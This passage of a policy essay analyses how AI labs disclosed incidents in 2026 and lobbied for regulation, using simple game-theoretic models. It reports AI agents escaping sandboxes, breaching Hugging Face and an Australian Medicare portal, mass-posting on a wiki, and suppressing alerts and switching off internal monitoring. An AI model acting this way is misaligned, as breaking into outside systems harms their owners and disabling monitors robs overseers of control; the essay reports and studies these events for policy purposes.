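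The conditions for that category were hard to apply. In July the public did not know whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had used every means available to finish the task without trying to hide anything. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed a test of hacking in a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. An increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, since the breach fell far short of mass injury or damage.

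They concluded that a duty to report was far from clear. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said flatly that there was no such duty, but it described the law as covering only incidents that cause harm, omitting the law's deception category.

The conditions are also circular. A report is meant to start an investigation, but a lab often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an incident points to a larger danger, until somebody has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead require labs to report anything likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour and security failures, and would give agencies the power to investigate afterwards.

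Even if the law had applied, it would have required very little detail. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more. On 26 August it published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. Both, however, came after the victim had gone public and when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny.

### The labs that said nothing

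KQED reported that by late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and the model went further than asked. OpenAI had disclosed another escape the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had reported nothing similar.

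Their silence could mean that they had no such failures, that they had failures and hid them, or that they never noticed. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 labs have had a containment failure and half of those disclose it. Thirty labs disclose, 30 hide a failure and 40 have nothing to report, so the chance that a silent lab is hiding a failure is 30 in 70, or about 43 per cent. A regulator that investigated only the labs that disclosed would be treating that chance as zero.

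Dye's problem arises in a real industry, because outsiders can't penalise a lab for withholding an incident if they don't know it had one. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The prime minister's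 office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the last nine to inform the prime minister's office. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information.

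Australia had no dedicated AI safety law that could have required notice. California's law would have been as hard to apply here as in the Hugging Face case. If it had applied, its 15-day deadline would have passed by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Three other government systems may also have been affected. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reports that he complained the company took too long. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies, and Information Age says it gave the government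 more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

This disclosure is harder to explain than the one in July. Suppose a lab loses 1 unit from the extra scrutiny that follows disclosure, and 4 units if it stays silent and is caught. Silence is then better for the lab only if the chance of getting caught is below a quarter. In July, Hugging Face was already investigating, so the chance was high. Services Australia, however, had apparently noticed nothing in 12 weeks, so a lab that cared only about these losses might have kept quiet. Either OpenAI cared about something else, such as getting the weakness fixed, or it had come to think outsiders would find out.

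It did have a recent reason to think so.

### From the wiki to a series of reports

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It also promised to publish a framework for reporting such behaviour. The email to Services Australia followed five days later, although OpenAI may have been preparing it for weeks.

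OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and began introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The six disclosures were the first under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Fortune, October 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

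A framework of this kind commits the lab in advance, which should make selective disclosure harder. But the lab still decides which incidents qualify, and outsiders can't check its list against a complete record.

In the lawsuit, the California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the 19 published cases were all events of this kind, the public had seen fewer than a quarter of them by mid-October. The two counts may not be comparable, because some published cases may have happened outside testing and many of the 80 may have been trivial. Even so, the state, which can issue subpoenas, had learned roughly how much evidence existed, and readers of the published reports could not have known this.

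The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to share information.

### What the discloser got in return

OpenAI's disclosures did not visibly bring it easier terms. In August, while the company was finishing its technical report, Alabama issued a subpoena over what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California also opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

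The first page of California's complaint cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against it. One was its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Another was a research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble in the weeks before the hack. The company had said something similar about late May.

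OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. In July, Arnold and Llerena had warned that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The lawsuit seems to be an example, and other labs may conclude that they should search their old records less thoroughly.

But OpenAI might have faced the same suit if it had said less. Its agents had attacked another company, the victim had already gone public, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Bonta's complaint is partly that the company was not open enough. He suggests that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", which is close to the scepticism that Milgrom's theory requires of a regulator. Albanese also objected to the delay rather than the disclosure itself. We can't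 know how either official would have treated a lab that had reported everything within a week.

OpenAI clearly lacked a reward it could count on for disclosing. When the EPA wanted chemical companies to hand over old studies in 1991, it told them in advance the maximum penalty they would face if they did. No official made AI labs a similar offer in 2026.

### Labs that asked for rules

As these incidents became public, the labs were also trying to influence the law. In March 2025, Axios (2025) described the top companies as having moved from "begging for regulation" to talking confidently about growth and beating China. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that by July 2026 OpenAI was lobbying state legislatures to pass AI safety laws acceptable to the industry, as an alternative to a stalled push for friendly federal legislation. Chris Lehane,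 OpenAI's head of global affairs, called this "reverse federalism", meaning that states would agree on rules that Congress could later adopt.

Lehane set out this support for state and federal rules in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the breach. The public scandal therefore can't be why OpenAI began asking for rules, though it may be why the company asked for more in September.

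In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. These requirements would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reporting. Developers would have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intentions. If a model got past another organisation's security and accessed, changed or destroyed protected material, the developer would have to promptly notify the victim in writing.

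OpenAI published its call for a duty of prompt notice on 9 September. The same day, San Francisco time, it notified Services Australia of the Medicare breach, which it had documented four weeks earlier. The email reached Australia in the early hours of 10 September. One could see this as hypocrisy, or as evidence that a company without a deadline is slow even when it favours prompt notice in principle.

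The new duty would place some burden on OpenAI, whose own agents had just done what it describes. But it would also bind competitors that had disclosed nothing. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) observes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Stanciuc also says that OpenAI originally opposed SB 53, which Lehane lists among the laws the company has supported.

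### A wait and a yardstick

In addition to the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block training or releases. Amodei opposed a general pause. Anthropic also said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of reporting by Axios.

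In the burden example, a lab would never volunteer evidence that it survived a six-week delay. That evidence suggests the lab can bear at least six weeks, and a regulator that wanted the longest bearable wait would require at least that. Amodei went further and proposed 90 days, but a proposal is not verifiable evidence. Anthropic did not prove how much a 90-day wait would burden it, or that it could not bear 180 days. A lab that feared a much longer wait could propose 90 days in the hope that legislators would settle on it.

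The example with a common burden explains the offer better, because a lab may gain by disclosing its limit if the rule also applies to others. If Anthropic waited alone, its rivals could catch up or pull ahead, but a wait required by law would hold them back too.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), reports that they suggested setting the limits by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity falls from 8 to 4 as the probability a model gives each correct next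 word rises from 1/8 to 1/4. A capability limit would therefore be a minimum perplexity, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before its model could score lower.

Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. He also objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A lab that had reached the limit could, for example, keep making its model better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word.

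Anthropic gave evidence about itself before anyone had settled the rule it might be used for. The ratchet effect suggests this is risky, because whoever sets the limit can now do so with Anthropic's models in mind. Anthropic may have judged the risk small because the limit would apply to everyone, or because it expected its objections to get the measure dropped. It may also simply have wanted a better measure. Whatever its reasons, its objections don't depend on its honesty, because other researchers can check whether a model's abilities grow while its perplexity stays the same.

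A lab's choice of measure deserves as much suspicion as its choice of which results to disclose. A lab has reason to prefer a measure that puts its own models far from the limit and its rivals' models close to it. Publishing every lab's figures on several measures would make such a preference easier to spot.

### What Congress offered

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

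In public, at least, the two sides were closer than in most of the models, where the lab wants a light burden and the regulator a heavy one. Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act both wanted evaluators inside labs, and Amodei accepted a government power to block AI models, which all three bills include. OpenAI asked for more on binding standards than the FRONTIER Act would impose.

The clearest gap in OpenAI's September list is liability to third parties, which is part of the SAFE AI Act. The list covers notice to outsiders whose systems a model has broken into but does not mention liability to them. The Hugging Face breach is the kind of event for which OpenAI might have had to pay. A lab that wanted to appear cooperative while conceding little would also omit liability, but OpenAI may have left it out because it was proposing safety rules rather than a reform of the law on damages.

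The labs also gave legislators much more evidence about danger than about cost. Lehane cited OpenAI's research showing that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. None of these proposals came with records showing how much revenue a lab would lose during a 90-day wait or how much an evaluator would cost. This fits the theorem's first assumption, since such records could only help a regulator that wanted to ask for more. But labs also have ordinary commercial reasons to keep them private.

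### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, Sacks argued that compliance costs would be harder on small companies building models for businesses than on the large labs.

The arithmetic supports part of this. If an audit costs $20 million, that is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion a year and 4 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The cost would be a much larger burden for a company about to reach the frontier than for one already there.

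OpenAI had answered this sort of objection in September, when Lehane wrote that the requirements should apply to the handful of well-resourced labs building the most capable systems, not to start-ups and small developers. He also argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because the labs currently set most of the rules for themselves. Amodei's proposals were likewise for frontier labs, and Anthropic could point to its six-week delay as a sacrifice it had made without being legally required to.

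These replies work well against the claim that the rules would crush small companies, if Congress wrote the exemptions into the law. They are weaker against the worry about the next company to reach the frontier. Anthropic's motive is also unclear from its delay, since a lab might accept a short delay to win a law that slowed everyone.

The models also leave out Sacks's response. A regulator that wanted to impose the heaviest burden a lab could bear would welcome a lab's offer to bear more, but a government that opposes heavy regulation may be suspicious of the same offer. Evidence of danger then does little to change the rules, whether or not labs volunteer it.

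### Why a lab might ask for a mandate

A lab can want a law that requires a precaution it would not take alone. Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. Waiting lowers a lab's own payoff by 1, but it also makes an accident less likely, which raises both labs' payoffs by 1. If only one lab waits, it also loses customers worth 3 to the other. If both wait, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. If one waits alone, it gets 1 − 1 − 3 = −3 and the other gets 1 + 3 = 4. If neither waits, both get 0. Each lab does better by not waiting, whatever the other does, so neither will wait by choice. A law that makes both wait would give each lab 1 instead of 0.

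Now suppose that a law has no effect on safety and costs each company 1 to obey. A large lab can afford this, but a small rival can't and closes, and the large lab picks up customers worth 2. Its net gain is again 1, and it could use the same wording in its request to Congress in both cases.

Labs have other reasons to ask for regulation. A lab may expect a law anyway and want to influence it, as firms do in the model of Suijs and Wielhouwer. It may prefer one national rule to many state rules, or hope that meeting an official standard would help it in court. A lab that has already disclosed its failures also gains when its rivals have to disclose theirs, because it is no longer the only target. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out is in effect an argument for mandatory reporting. The people who run these companies may also be frightened of what they are building.

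The events of 2026 fit several of these explanations. Most of the disclosures came from one company, which was under unusual pressure, and the negotiations had not yet produced a federal law. These events can establish that labs sometimes volunteer damaging evidence and sometimes ask for stricter rules, which a crude reading of the theory would rule out. But they are not enough to determine how often labs do either, or what labs would do if the rules were about to become binding.

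A lab's support for the SAFE AI Act's liability clause would be better evidence of its motives than its support for any of the proposals so far. If the lab's own agents had already attacked outsiders, it would bear much of the cost itself, so its support would be hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors.
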